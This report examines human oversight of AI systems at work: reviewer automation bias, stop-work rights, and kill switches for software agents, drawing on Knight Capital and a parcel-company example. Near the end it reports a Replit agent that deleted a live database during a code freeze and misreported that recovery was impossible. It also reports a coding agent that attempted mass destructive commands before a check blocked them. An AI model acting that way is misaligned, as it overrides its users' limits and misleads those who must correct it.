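Fear of blame can also cause rubber-stamping. If the depot manager rejects a flag and the driver turns out to be stealing parcels, everybody will know she let him off, but if she confirms a wrong flag, probably only the driver will ever know. The EDPS notes that reviewers may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it proves to be right.

The company can reduce this fear by investigating the cause of a mistake before it considers disciplining anyone. After the flood, it should have asked why the app had no code for a closed road and why the manager's screen did not show the police closure. The manager would still be responsible for confirming flags she hadn't opened, but not for overlooking evidence the company never gave her.

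### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS report lists twelve assumptions that organisations and legislators wrongly make about human oversight, and illustrates each with at least one case.

| Mistaken assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The system will only meet the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and its driver died |
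| It will pass unusual cases to a person | Babylon's symptom checker, which served NHS patients in the UK, missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists did much worse when an AI suggestion was wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed an algorithm's estimate of who would reoffend |
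| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Ofqual's outside advisers had no power to change the algorithm it used for exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing expected 737 MAX pilots to cope when an automatic system misbehaved, and two planes crashed |
| Reviewers have the means to override the system | Polish job advisers had the formal power but could rarely use it well |
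| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight makes up for a system's faults | IBM's Watson for Oncology suggested unsafe treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge it |
| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a tool that predicts severe partner violence |
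| Reviewers are able to do it | Uber's safety driver was not watching the road |
| Reviewers have the right intentions | Australian officials issued automated welfare debts without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume |

The list is a useful set of questions to ask before a launch, but it doesn't show how often oversight fails, because the EDPS picked cases that went wrong. The entry on explanations also needs qualifying. In the same report, the EDPS recommends explanations to help reviewers and cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI.

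Better reviewers would not have fixed every system in the table. The Australian scheme, Robodebt, often calculated debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. The government later conceded that debts calculated this way had no proper legal basis. An official could have checked the arithmetic on every notice and still demanded money that people did not owe.

### Whether review gives cover to faulty systems

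In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. He says the policies also do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by promising that a person will catch its mistakes, then blame that person when it fails. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

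The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says in its report that organisations should reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, rather than rely on reviewers to limit the harm. Its checklist states that organisations should not use a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful results until it has been fixed.

The best-known evidence that human reviewers can catch a system's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score and decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even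 when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The staff were making real decisions outside an experiment, so the study seriously challenges the view that reviewers always defer. But it covers only one office, and staff who follow wrong scores less often may still follow many of them. The screeners also had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them.

Recruiters have also made an AI system's choices fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured the gender fairness of shortlists, with higher scores for fairer ones. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 by themselves and 0.791 after recruiters had chosen among them. Recruiters who searched without recommendations scored 0.813, so in this comparison the reviewers corrected most of the unfairness that the AI had introduced. But in a hiring experiment that *BiasLab* (2026) cites, people who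 got recommendations from a racially biased AI chose its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, although without AI they chose equally across groups.

Green is still right to demand evidence. Review evidently works in some offices and fails in others, so a company has to test its own reviewers rather than assume they will resemble the Allegheny call screeners.

### Design choices for the review

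Having reviewers form a judgement before they see the AI's output can reduce automation bias. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on a study led by Orson Xu that tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, with an AI tool for skin conditions. Participants, including the doctors, deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first. Judging first does not fully prevent this bias, because doctors in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues did so and still abandoned some correct answers.

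It is hard for a reviewer to judge flagged cases independently of the system. A depot manager who knows that the system has flagged every driver in her queue knows its opinion before she opens a file. The company could occasionally give her a mix of flagged and unflagged drivers' records, without saying which are which, and ask whom she would suspend. This takes extra time, so it makes more sense as a periodic test than as a daily routine.

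A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses. The EDPS report distinguishes between sequential review, where one person checks the other's decision, and parallel review, where neither sees the other's answer. Parallel review costs more but prevents the second person from deferring to the first. If each reviewer independently catches 55% of errors, both miss about 20% (0.45 × 0.45). The gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same errors. Two managers looking at the same delivery log would both have missed the closed bridge, so the second reviewer should have different evidence, or at least ring the driver.

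Many review screens require a reason for rejecting an output but only a click to accept it, which makes accepting less work. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, some workers had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. When the decision is whether to suspend a driver, however, a missed error costs the driver his income, so the company should not make accepting the suspension easier than rejecting it.

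The remedy is to require a reason whichever answer the reviewer gives. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers justify their decisions in their own words. The depot manager could answer one question for every flag, such as "What did you check besides the delivery log?" Beck's experiment did not test this. A tired reviewer can paste the same sentence into every case, so the company would have to read some of the answers.

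Companies also try to help reviewers by changing what they see, with mixed results:

- Explanations made people follow correct advice more often in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), from 69.9% of the time to 74.6%. But they overrode wrong advice only 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance.
- A clearer display of an AI agent's work helped people find errors faster in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). They became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.
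- An assistant that pointed to evidence in court files raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). It also saved time. Reviewers were checking requirements such as a debtor's address or the date of the last payment.
- A warning about doubtful advice helped the doctors who received it in a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who randomly divided 72 doctors into two groups. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors who saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only its recommendations. The rating came from three other AI models.

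Help seems to work best when it points people to a fact they can check or a case they should doubt. The traffic light is of limited use to the parcel company, because three more models reading "delivery attempted" would probably all have given the flag a green light.

Whatever design a company chooses, it can measure how well human review works by adding cases with known errors to reviewers' queues and counting how many they catch. Airports already test luggage screeners this way. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn at once whether they caught or missed them. This keeps them alert and shows how well they perform.

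The parcel company could plant old flags that it knows were wrong, with the names and dates changed, and block any suspension that results. It should plant valid flags as well, because a manager who rejected every flag would catch every error. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are all obvious typing mistakes, reviewers will score well whether or not they would notice a closed bridge. If the company uses the scores to punish individuals, reviewers will put their effort into spotting the tests.

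### Reviewing 400 flags a month

The depot manager takes about five minutes to read the file behind a flag, but after the flood the file was not enough. If she also checks the van's route, looks for road closures and rings the driver, each flag takes 20 minutes. At that rate, 400 flags take about 133 hours a month, most of a full-time job. If the company gives her 20 hours a month, she has three minutes per flag.

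The manager lets many flagged drivers off with a warning, but suppose 40 of the 400 flags contain a mistake that will get a driver wrongly suspended unless she catches it. The company plants 20 errors of the same kind over a month, which adds an hour to her work, and she catches 11, or 55%. If she does equally well on the real errors, she catches 22 of the 40 and wrongly suspends about 18 drivers a month.

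Twenty tests give only a rough estimate. Her true detection rate could plausibly be from 32% to 77%, which would mean about 9 to 27 wrongful suspensions a month. If the company ran the tests for five months and she caught 55 of 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 45% to 65%, or 14 to 22 wrongful suspensions a month. The company shouldn't wait that long to act, because even nine a month is a bad result.

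The company could improve on this without paying for 133 hours of review by splitting the work into two stages. In the first, the manager spends three minutes on each flag and can only dismiss it or pass it on. In the second, a manager from another depot spends 20 minutes on each remaining flag, checking the van's route and the driver's account, and only this manager can suspend anyone. If 100 flags reach the second stage, the review takes 53 hours in total, 20 for the first stage and 33 for the second. Because the first manager can't suspend anyone, a hurried mistake at that stage can't by itself cause a wrongful suspension, though it can let off a driver who should have been suspended.

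The company should then repeat the test. If the managers now catch 17 of 20 planted errors, the estimate falls to six wrongful suspensions a month, although with so few tests, part of the improvement could be luck. If they still catch only about half, the company should stop suspending drivers based on these flags until it has corrected the system. It could start by adding a "road closed" code to the drivers' app, which would keep some wrong flags from reaching a manager.

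## Giving workers the authority to stop AI-driven work

When the parcel company's routing agent sent 60 vans towards a flooded bridge, a driver could have protected herself by refusing to drive on, but the other 59 vans would still have been on the same route. The dispatcher protected all the drivers by stopping the agent. Many countries give workers a legal right to refuse work that endangers them. Rules that let a worker stop other people's work are much rarer, and most come from physically dangerous industries such as offshore drilling.

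### Refusing dangerous work

The right to refuse has an international basis in the ILO's 1981 *Convention (No.155) concerning Occupational Safety and Health and the Working Environment*. A country that ratifies it must protect workers from "undue consequences" if they leave a situation they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. Workers must report the danger to their supervisor, and the employer can't make them return while it continues. In June 2022 the ILO's conference declared a safe and healthy working environment a fundamental right at work and made the convention a fundamental one, according to the ILO (2023). Member states must now respect its principles even if they have not ratified it.

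The European Union's *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989) forbids employers to penalise workers who leave because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. Under Article 8, a worker who sees a serious and imminent danger to herself or others and can't reach her supervisor must also be able to take steps to avert it. Her employer may not penalise her for this unless she was careless or negligent. This could protect a dispatcher who stops a routing agent to avert such a danger, but only if she couldn't reach her supervisor.

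The United States has a narrower rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). At a Whirlpool factory in Ohio, maintenance workers sometimes had to step onto a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. In June 1974, one fell through it and died. Twelve days later, two others refused to work on the screen, and the company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of their shift and reprimanded them in writing.

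The regulation that the court upheld lets workers refuse a task in good faith if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury and there is too little time to bring in an inspector. Where possible, they must first ask the employer to fix the problem. The employer doesn't have to pay them for the time they refuse to work. The court also noted that the regulation gives workers no power to remove other people from the danger, and that they risk dismissal if a judge later decides they acted unreasonably.

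### Halting work for other people

Under the *Work Health and Safety Act 2011*, the general safety law in the Australian state of New South Wales, a worker may refuse work if they have a "reasonable concern" about a serious risk from immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard. An elected health and safety representative may direct the workers in their group to stop on the same grounds. The representative must have completed training, and must consult the employer first unless the danger is too urgent.

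The current US rule for offshore oil and gas goes further by giving everyone on site, including contractors, the "responsibility and authority" to stop work that creates imminent danger, without fear of reprisal (eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations). Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Regulators tightened offshore safety rules after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement added a compulsory stop-work programme in a rule published in the Federal Register (2013).

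Some commenters wanted the programme to stay voluntary. They pointed out that in past accidents workers had the authority to stop work but hesitated to use it because they feared reprisals. The regulator replied that the programme had to be mandatory so that everyone would know their responsibility. That reason doesn't address the fear of reprisals, which may deter even workers who know their responsibility.

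| Rule | Whose work can the person stop? | On what suspicion? | Who decides on the restart? | What about lost pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US refusal rule | Their own | Real danger of death or serious injury, with no time for an inspection | No named person | The employer need not pay |
| New South Wales, any worker | Their own | Reasonable concern about a serious risk from imminent exposure | No named person; either side can ask for an inspector | Continuity of employment protected if the worker accepts suitable alternative work |
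| New South Wales, elected representative | That of workers in their group | The same, usually after consulting the employer | The same | The same |
| US offshore rule | Anyone's | Imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | The person with ultimate authority over the facility | Not covered |

### From the stop to the restart

Stop-work programmes usually follow six steps, which the parcel company could have applied to the flood like this:

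1. Stop. The dispatcher halts the routing agent and tells drivers to wait somewhere safe.
2. Notify. She tells the depot managers and whoever maintains the agent.
3. Assess. They find that the agent's map still shows the bridge as open.
4. Correct. Someone marks the bridge as closed and checks that the agent's new routes avoid it.
5. Authorise the restart. A named manager confirms the correction and switches the agent back on.
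6. Share the lesson. The company tells its other depots, and the people who run the flagging and refund systems, that Monday's delivery records are unreliable.

After the flood, the company skipped the last step, so its flagging system counted missed deliveries that the dispatch desk could already have explained.

A company writing such a procedure must decide who may stop the work. The driver in the queue sees the water first, but she can't see the other vans and may not have a way to halt the agent. The company could let any driver call a stop and require the dispatcher to carry it out immediately, as the offshore rule does. Making the software stop safely is a separate, technical problem.

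The *level of suspicion* required is more contentious. Offshore companies asked the regulator to limit stop-work authority to dangers that were "significant" as well as imminent, because most of their operations carry some danger. The regulator declined, saying that significant risk is difficult to quantify, though operators kept some freedom to decide which activities their programmes should address. For an AI system, the standard should be based on what the worker can observe. A driver who can see that a road is under water shouldn't be expected to know whether the fault lies in the map, the model or a late data feed.

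The decision to restart should rest with somebody who is not simply under pressure to catch up. Commenters told the offshore regulator that the immediate task supervisor should decide, but the regulator insisted on the person responsible for the whole facility, who must record the decision in writing. Software calls for extra caution because a routing agent restarted with the old map will look normal until it picks the same bridge again, whereas a crew that has stopped because of a gas leak can smell whether the gas has gone.

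Finally, someone has to bear the *lost pay and output* when work stops. If drivers lose wages whenever they stop, the company is penalising the people with the least money for being cautious. It should pay them for the time.

Automated scoring can also defeat a ban on reprisals. In New South Wales it is a crime for an employer to punish someone mainly because they used a safety power. If the prosecution proves the harm and the use of the power, and has some evidence linking them, the employer must prove that its main reason was different. But if software lowers a driver's rating for deliveries she missed while using that power, her manager can truthfully deny punishing her. The company therefore has to keep the time she was stopped out of the data. If it disciplines her anyway, she will need an appeal like those described in "Running an appeal route for workers".

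### Toyota's andon cord

The best-known example of workers having the authority to stop work is Toyota's *andon* cord, a rope along the assembly line that any worker who notices a problem can pull. Pulling it lights a signal and calls a team leader, who has until the car reaches the next work zone to solve the problem. Jeffrey Liker, in *The Toyota Way* (2004), puts this time at about 15 to 30 seconds on a line that makes a car a minute. If the leader does not cancel the signal in time, that section of the line stops automatically.

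At Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and typically one of those pulls stopped the line, according to Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study. So each worker asked for help roughly every 40 minutes, and leaders solved more than nine in ten of the problems before production halted.

These figures come from one factory more than 30 years ago, and it is easier to spot a badly fitted seat belt than to judge an algorithm. Two features still transfer well: workers can ask for help without first deciding that the problem is bad enough to stop the line, and the line stops anyway if nobody responds. The parcel company could put a button in its drivers' app that calls the dispatcher. If she didn't answer within two minutes, the agent would stop sending vans to that area.

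### Why workers don't use the authority they have

Formal authority to stop work often makes less difference than companies expect. Greenshields (2017), in *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, interviewed six experienced employees and concluded that these schemes don't work in practice the way organisations advertise them. Six interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, but larger studies have had similar results.

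Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, used focus groups to study what helps or hinders workers in stopping work. They found that stopping depends on much more than an individual's willingness. Workers worried about others' reactions, their credibility and their jobs, and people disagreed about what was dangerous. A written policy helped because workers could cite it as their reason for stopping. The presence of other people may also discourage workers from stopping. *The stop work authority approach*, a trade article from ISHN, attributes this to the bystander effect, in which each person in a group assumes that someone else will act. That is plausible on a building site, and perhaps more so among 60 drivers who all received the same route, but the article does not test this explanation.

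*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) draws on three months of fieldwork at a water utility to examine ordinary cases of stopping work, because focus groups tend to produce memorable, difficult ones. One researcher rode along with six repair crews, ten operators in all, and interviewed supervisors and safety staff. The researchers counted a job as stopped whenever a crew considered not finishing it, or decided not to finish it, at the assigned time with the usual people.

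By that measure, crews stopped at least one job on more than half of the days observed. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, usually because another crew had better equipment or more people, or because the job would outlast their shift. They told the dispatchers what the next crew would need, and nobody asked them to justify the decision. They didn't think of these handovers as safety decisions, even though the next crew could often do the job more safely.

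Safety checklists had much less influence. All but one of the crews said that some items on that day's checklists were impossible to comply with, but they carried on because any replacement crew would have faced the same problem. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when an operator realised that a job was inside a rail corridor and asked for a rail observer. He hadn't opened the checklist, though he evidently knew what was on it, and stopping would make this job safer.

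Crews were more reluctant to stop work when they had already dug a hole in the road, when no other crew was free, or when customers had no water. Havinga and colleagues therefore advise companies to rely less on assertiveness training and formal permission, and to give workers another way to get the job done. Companies can create specialist crews to take over difficult jobs, teach new staff when to hand work over, and involve operators in planning.

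The study covers one organisation, and most of the stops it counted involved no obvious danger. An operator who readily hands over a job because it needs a bigger digger might still hesitate to contradict an angry boss. The study also doesn't show that formal authority is useless, since these crews already worked somewhere that took their concerns seriously. But the advice suits AI-driven work well. The dispatcher will put off stopping the routing agent if that leaves 60 drivers with no routes, but stopping it becomes a routine choice if she can switch them to the fixed routes they used last year.

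### Nurses' alerts and warehouse quotas

A right to refuse work that endangers the worker does not cover nurses when the danger is to a patient. In March 2025 the Associated Press reported that an alert at a Nevada hospital had flagged a new patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital's protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. The nurse, Adam Hart, found that the patient was on dialysis, which made so much fluid dangerous, but the supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. The patient got a slower infusion only after a doctor intervened.

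National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses in 2023. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those, 17% said they could override it, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed a doctor's or supervisor's permission. The union campaigns against many uses of AI in hospitals, and nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so the survey is a poor guide to how often this happens in hospitals generally. The answers about overriding are more informative because they come from about 250 nurses who had disagreed with a system.

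Hart needed the power to disregard one instruction. Switching off the alert for the whole ward could have harmed a later patient who did have sepsis. A hospital should let nurses disregard an alert for their own patient. It should also give them a quick way to report a suspected fault to someone who can suspend the system and arrange manual checks.

Warehouse software that sets the pace of work endangers workers themselves, but usually slowly. A packer who lifts boxes too fast may injure her back over several months. The US refusal rule is poorly suited to such injuries because it requires a danger too urgent to wait for an inspection. The New South Wales wording suits them better because it requires imminent *exposure* to the hazard, but arguably not imminent injury.

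California's Assembly Bill 701, passed in 2021, bars large warehouse employers from requiring workers to meet a quota that prevents them from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Employers also may not punish workers for missing such a quota, or one they were never told about. Workers can therefore lawfully ignore the software's target in these cases, but they can't switch it off for everyone else. Enforcement also depends on identifying the quota. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to disclose quotas at two warehouses, while the company maintained that it did not use fixed quotas.

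### The New South Wales law on digital work systems

In February 2026, New South Wales became the first Australian state to specifically regulate the safety risks of AI at work, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* (2026). The law covers any "digital work system", defined as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. Employers must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that these systems do not put workers' health and safety at risk.

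Employers have a further duty when a system allocates work. The lower house's version of the law, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026*, required them to consider whether the system leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination. The upper house amended the bill, but the regulator's summary of the final law, SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, confirms that employers must consider a list of specific risks.

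The Act also strengthens unions' power to inspect. A union official who holds an entry permit and suspects a breach can require the employer to help them examine the system. The official must give at least 48 hours' notice, but no more than 14 days'. This may be the Act's most useful provision for warehouse workers, who can feel that the pace is too fast but can't see how the software sets it.

In mid-2026, only the provisions for preparing guidelines on the inspection power were in force. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains that the rest will begin on a date the government announces. The inspection power can't start until at least a month after the regulator publishes the guidelines.

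Workers and their representatives still have their older powers to stop work, whether a foreman or an algorithm sets the task, but the Act does not add a new one. Reformers elsewhere in Australia have concentrated on similar duties. An October 2026 review of the country's model safety laws called for a national strategy on AI risks such as surveillance and work intensity, and for stronger worker representation, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement by the ACTU, Australia's union federation.

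### What union contracts add

Some contracts let workers disregard or refuse AI. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with film and television studios bars companies from requiring writers to use generative AI such as ChatGPT. A writer can refuse to use it on her own script but can't stop the studio from using it elsewhere. The UPS and Spanish banking clauses on automated decisions likewise restrict how managers may use a system's output but leave the system running.

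Other contracts don't mention AI but still let workers stop work. Dockworkers on the US west coast may stop when they believe in good faith that continuing would immediately endanger health and safety, and an arbitrator settles any dispute. This would cover danger from a crane's faulty software as well as from a worn cable. In return, their union promises not to use safety as a "gimmick".

A union can also challenge an AI system as a whole, but slowly. Journalists at the news outlet Politico have a contract that requires notice and human oversight of certain AI tools. In late 2025, over a year after Politico first published some of the disputed AI-written summaries, an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the contract.

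No law or major union agreement seems to give workers in general a specific right to halt AI-driven work. The EU's AI Act comes close, but it places the duty to act on the company. Once the Act's postponed high-risk rules apply, Article 26 will require a company that deploys a high-risk system to suspend it if the company has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. An employee's warning could give the company that reason.

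### When the danger is to a customer

A refund clerk may notice that an AI system is refusing claims from streets nobody could reach. She can't rely on the right to refuse dangerous work, because neither she nor most of the customers are in physical danger. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of consumer or data protection law, but reporting a fault doesn't stop the system from refusing more claims. If she switches it off without permission, her employer may treat that as misconduct.

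Her employer therefore has to give her the authority. The offshore rule is a useful precedent because workers can use it to prevent serious environmental damage even when no one on the rig is in danger. A company could extend the same idea to serious or repeated harm to customers' finances or rights.

For refunds, it is probably best to pause only refusals. The system would keep paying valid claims, and refusals would wait until someone had investigated the problem. At 10,000 refusals a month, a one-day pause delays about 330. Those customers get their refusals a day late if the clerk is wrong. If she is right, most of the people affected by the flood are never wrongly refused, so they don't need to know that they could challenge a refusal. The company might let any clerk pause refusals for a day after finding three with the same apparent fault, and require a manager's approval to extend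 the pause.

### Managers' worry about needless stops

Managers reasonably fear that workers who can stop a system will do so too often, out of caution or to gain an advantage in a dispute. Each stop costs money and may inconvenience customers. If it takes an hour to confirm that nothing is wrong, a nervous employee could disrupt a whole depot.

Suppose stopping the routing agent leaves 60 vans idle for half an hour, at £30 an hour for each van and driver. Each stop would cost £900. If the company has 20 such stops a year and 19 are needless, the needless ones cost £17,100, which is less than the price of a typical new van and far less than the cost of a driver's death. If drivers had fixed routes to fall back on, most vans would keep moving and the cost would be much lower.

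A needless stop can do more harm in other systems. It may delay treatment in a hospital, or let thieves through at a bank that halts its fraud checks. Before giving many people the power to stop such a system, the organisation should limit what a stop halts or have a manual substitute ready. As with the andon cord, most calls for help need not halt anything if somebody competent answers quickly.

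Workers at the water utility had their own reason not to stop too often, because they knew an unfinished job would fall to a colleague. Crews at the most remote depot, who were most likely to hear what happened next, mentioned this most. An employer that punishes honest mistakes adds little to that restraint and discourages workers from stopping when they should. In New South Wales, safety representatives are not personally liable for what they do in good faith, but a tribunal can disqualify one who uses the power for an improper purpose.

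Conflicts of interest still matter when deciding who may stop which system. Drivers have a reason to want the flagging system switched off even when it is working properly. The parcel company could let them request an urgent pause and require a manager from another depot to decide the same day. But every driver can have the power to stop a van before a flooded bridge, because nobody gains much by doing so.

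## Building a stop that works on software agents

When the dispatcher stopped the routing agent at ten o'clock, it made no more changes, but the drivers still had its last routes on their screens. Those routes led to the flooded bridge, so she had to reroute the vans herself.

A stop button for a software agent has to pause new actions, cancel those under way, and withdraw the agent's access to other systems in case the pause fails. The company then has to undo what it can and continue the work by hand.

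| Mechanism | What it leaves running | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause new actions | Actions already sent, and people following earlier instructions | The dispatcher on duty, at any driver's request |
| Cancel actions under way | The effects of completed actions | The dispatcher |
| Withdraw access | Helper agents with their own logins | An engineer on call, who needs nobody's permission |
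| Undo | Whatever people or other systems have already done in response | A manager who knows the records, with an engineer |
| Continue by hand | Other systems that still use the agent's bad data | The dispatcher and depot staff |

A pause usually relies on the agent's own software, which may have frozen. Withdrawing access doesn't rely on that software, because other systems then refuse the agent's requests. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can start *sub-agents* to do part of the task, and that these may have their own credentials. If an engineer cancels only the main agent's credentials, its sub-agents could go on changing routes. The company needs a list of every credential and a way to cancel them all at once.

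It also needs to be able to do this without the supplier's help. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, says that firms using outside trading algorithms should be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. The briefing is not binding, but a parcel company could put the same condition in its contract.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system's "stop" button to bring it to a halt in a safe state, but doesn't define a safe state or set how quickly the system must reach it. Freezing the routing agent is not safe if its last route leads into a river. A safe state might be a message telling drivers to wait somewhere dry, followed by last year's fixed routes. The company has to choose the safe state in advance because a dispatcher with 60 vans on the road won't have time to design one.

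### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial firms have long experience of this problem, because trading software can lose money faster than people can react. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, took 45 minutes to stop a faulty program and lost more than $460 million. The US securities regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes what happened.

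Knight had installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. The function was meant to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer, but Knight had disabled that check by accident in 2005. As a result, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades.

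Knight had several chances to stop earlier. From about 8.01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not show the limit, raise an alarm or block further orders.

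Technology staff then looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers developed the same fault.

The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight's staff did not need to find the missed server before disconnecting the system. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting after ten minutes might have limited the loss to about $100 million. The loss could well have been lower still, because the failed repair probably made the later minutes worse. Knight already had controls that automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they passed a loss limit, but it had none for the router.

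By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. Cancelling the remaining orders could not have saved it, because it could only close those positions at a loss. It later paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

### What trading rules require

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so that they can stop one without stopping the rest. A company that runs several software agents under one shared login could not trace an action to one agent and stop only that agent.

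ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows firms to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, provided that a single decision can withdraw all orders or any part of them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to act as a backup by cancelling a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to do so itself.

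The US has a different rule, which Knight broke. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to block erroneous orders, and orders over preset limits, before they reach the market. This is a duty to prevent bad orders, and it doesn't expressly require a firm to be able to cancel all its open orders at once. American regulators mostly leave that to guidance and to the exchanges:

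- FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015), from the brokers' self-regulatory body, suggests that firms should be able to disable an algorithm quickly "with a minimal number of steps".
- The US futures regulator proposed detailed rules on automated trading in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020, according to the CFTC (2020).
- Nasdaq offers a kill switch that blocks a firm's new orders and cancels its open ones when its exposure passes a limit the firm has set.

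The EU rule on repetition is probably the most useful one for other kinds of agent. After an algorithm has executed a strategy a set number of times, the trading system must switch off automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Knight's router made almost 19,000 trades per customer order on average. A sensible limit on repetition could have halted it long before anyone understood the fault.

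### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. The agent deleted his company's live database during a "code freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had deleted "our entire database", and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that it had deleted live data. Masad called this "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible.

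The freeze apparently existed only as an instruction to the agent, and AI models do not always follow instructions. A technical freeze would have removed the agent's permission to change the database. Fortune (2025) reported that Masad's fixes included automatically separating test databases from live ones and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the live code. Both limit what the agent can change, even if it doesn't follow instructions.

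The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data with a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state. He tried it anyway, and it worked. Staff should therefore test a backup themselves rather than rely on an agent's account of what it has destroyed. A rollback can also undo useful work. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback affects the entire development environment, including the user's edits. Someone who rolls back to noon loses everything useful done since then, so much less work is lost when backups are frequent.

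Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the company. During a long session, its coding agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check blocked the commands before they ran. Anthropic was promoting the check when it published this account. Still, the check avoided the delay that was so expensive at Knight, because nobody had to notice the problem first.

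### How many changes an agent makes before it stops

The number of actions an agent takes during a fault is its speed multiplied by the time people need to stop it. Suppose the parcel company's map is wrong again. The routing agent makes 30 changes a minute, and the dispatcher takes eight minutes to notice, three to decide and one to halt it. In those 12 minutes the agent makes 360 changes. If the company had capped the agent at 5 changes a minute, it would have made 60.

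| What the company improves | Calculation | Changes before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 × 12 minutes | 360 |
| The halt takes 10 seconds instead of a minute | 30 × 11 minutes 10 seconds | 335 |
| An alert cuts noticing from eight minutes to two | 30 × 6 minutes | 180 |
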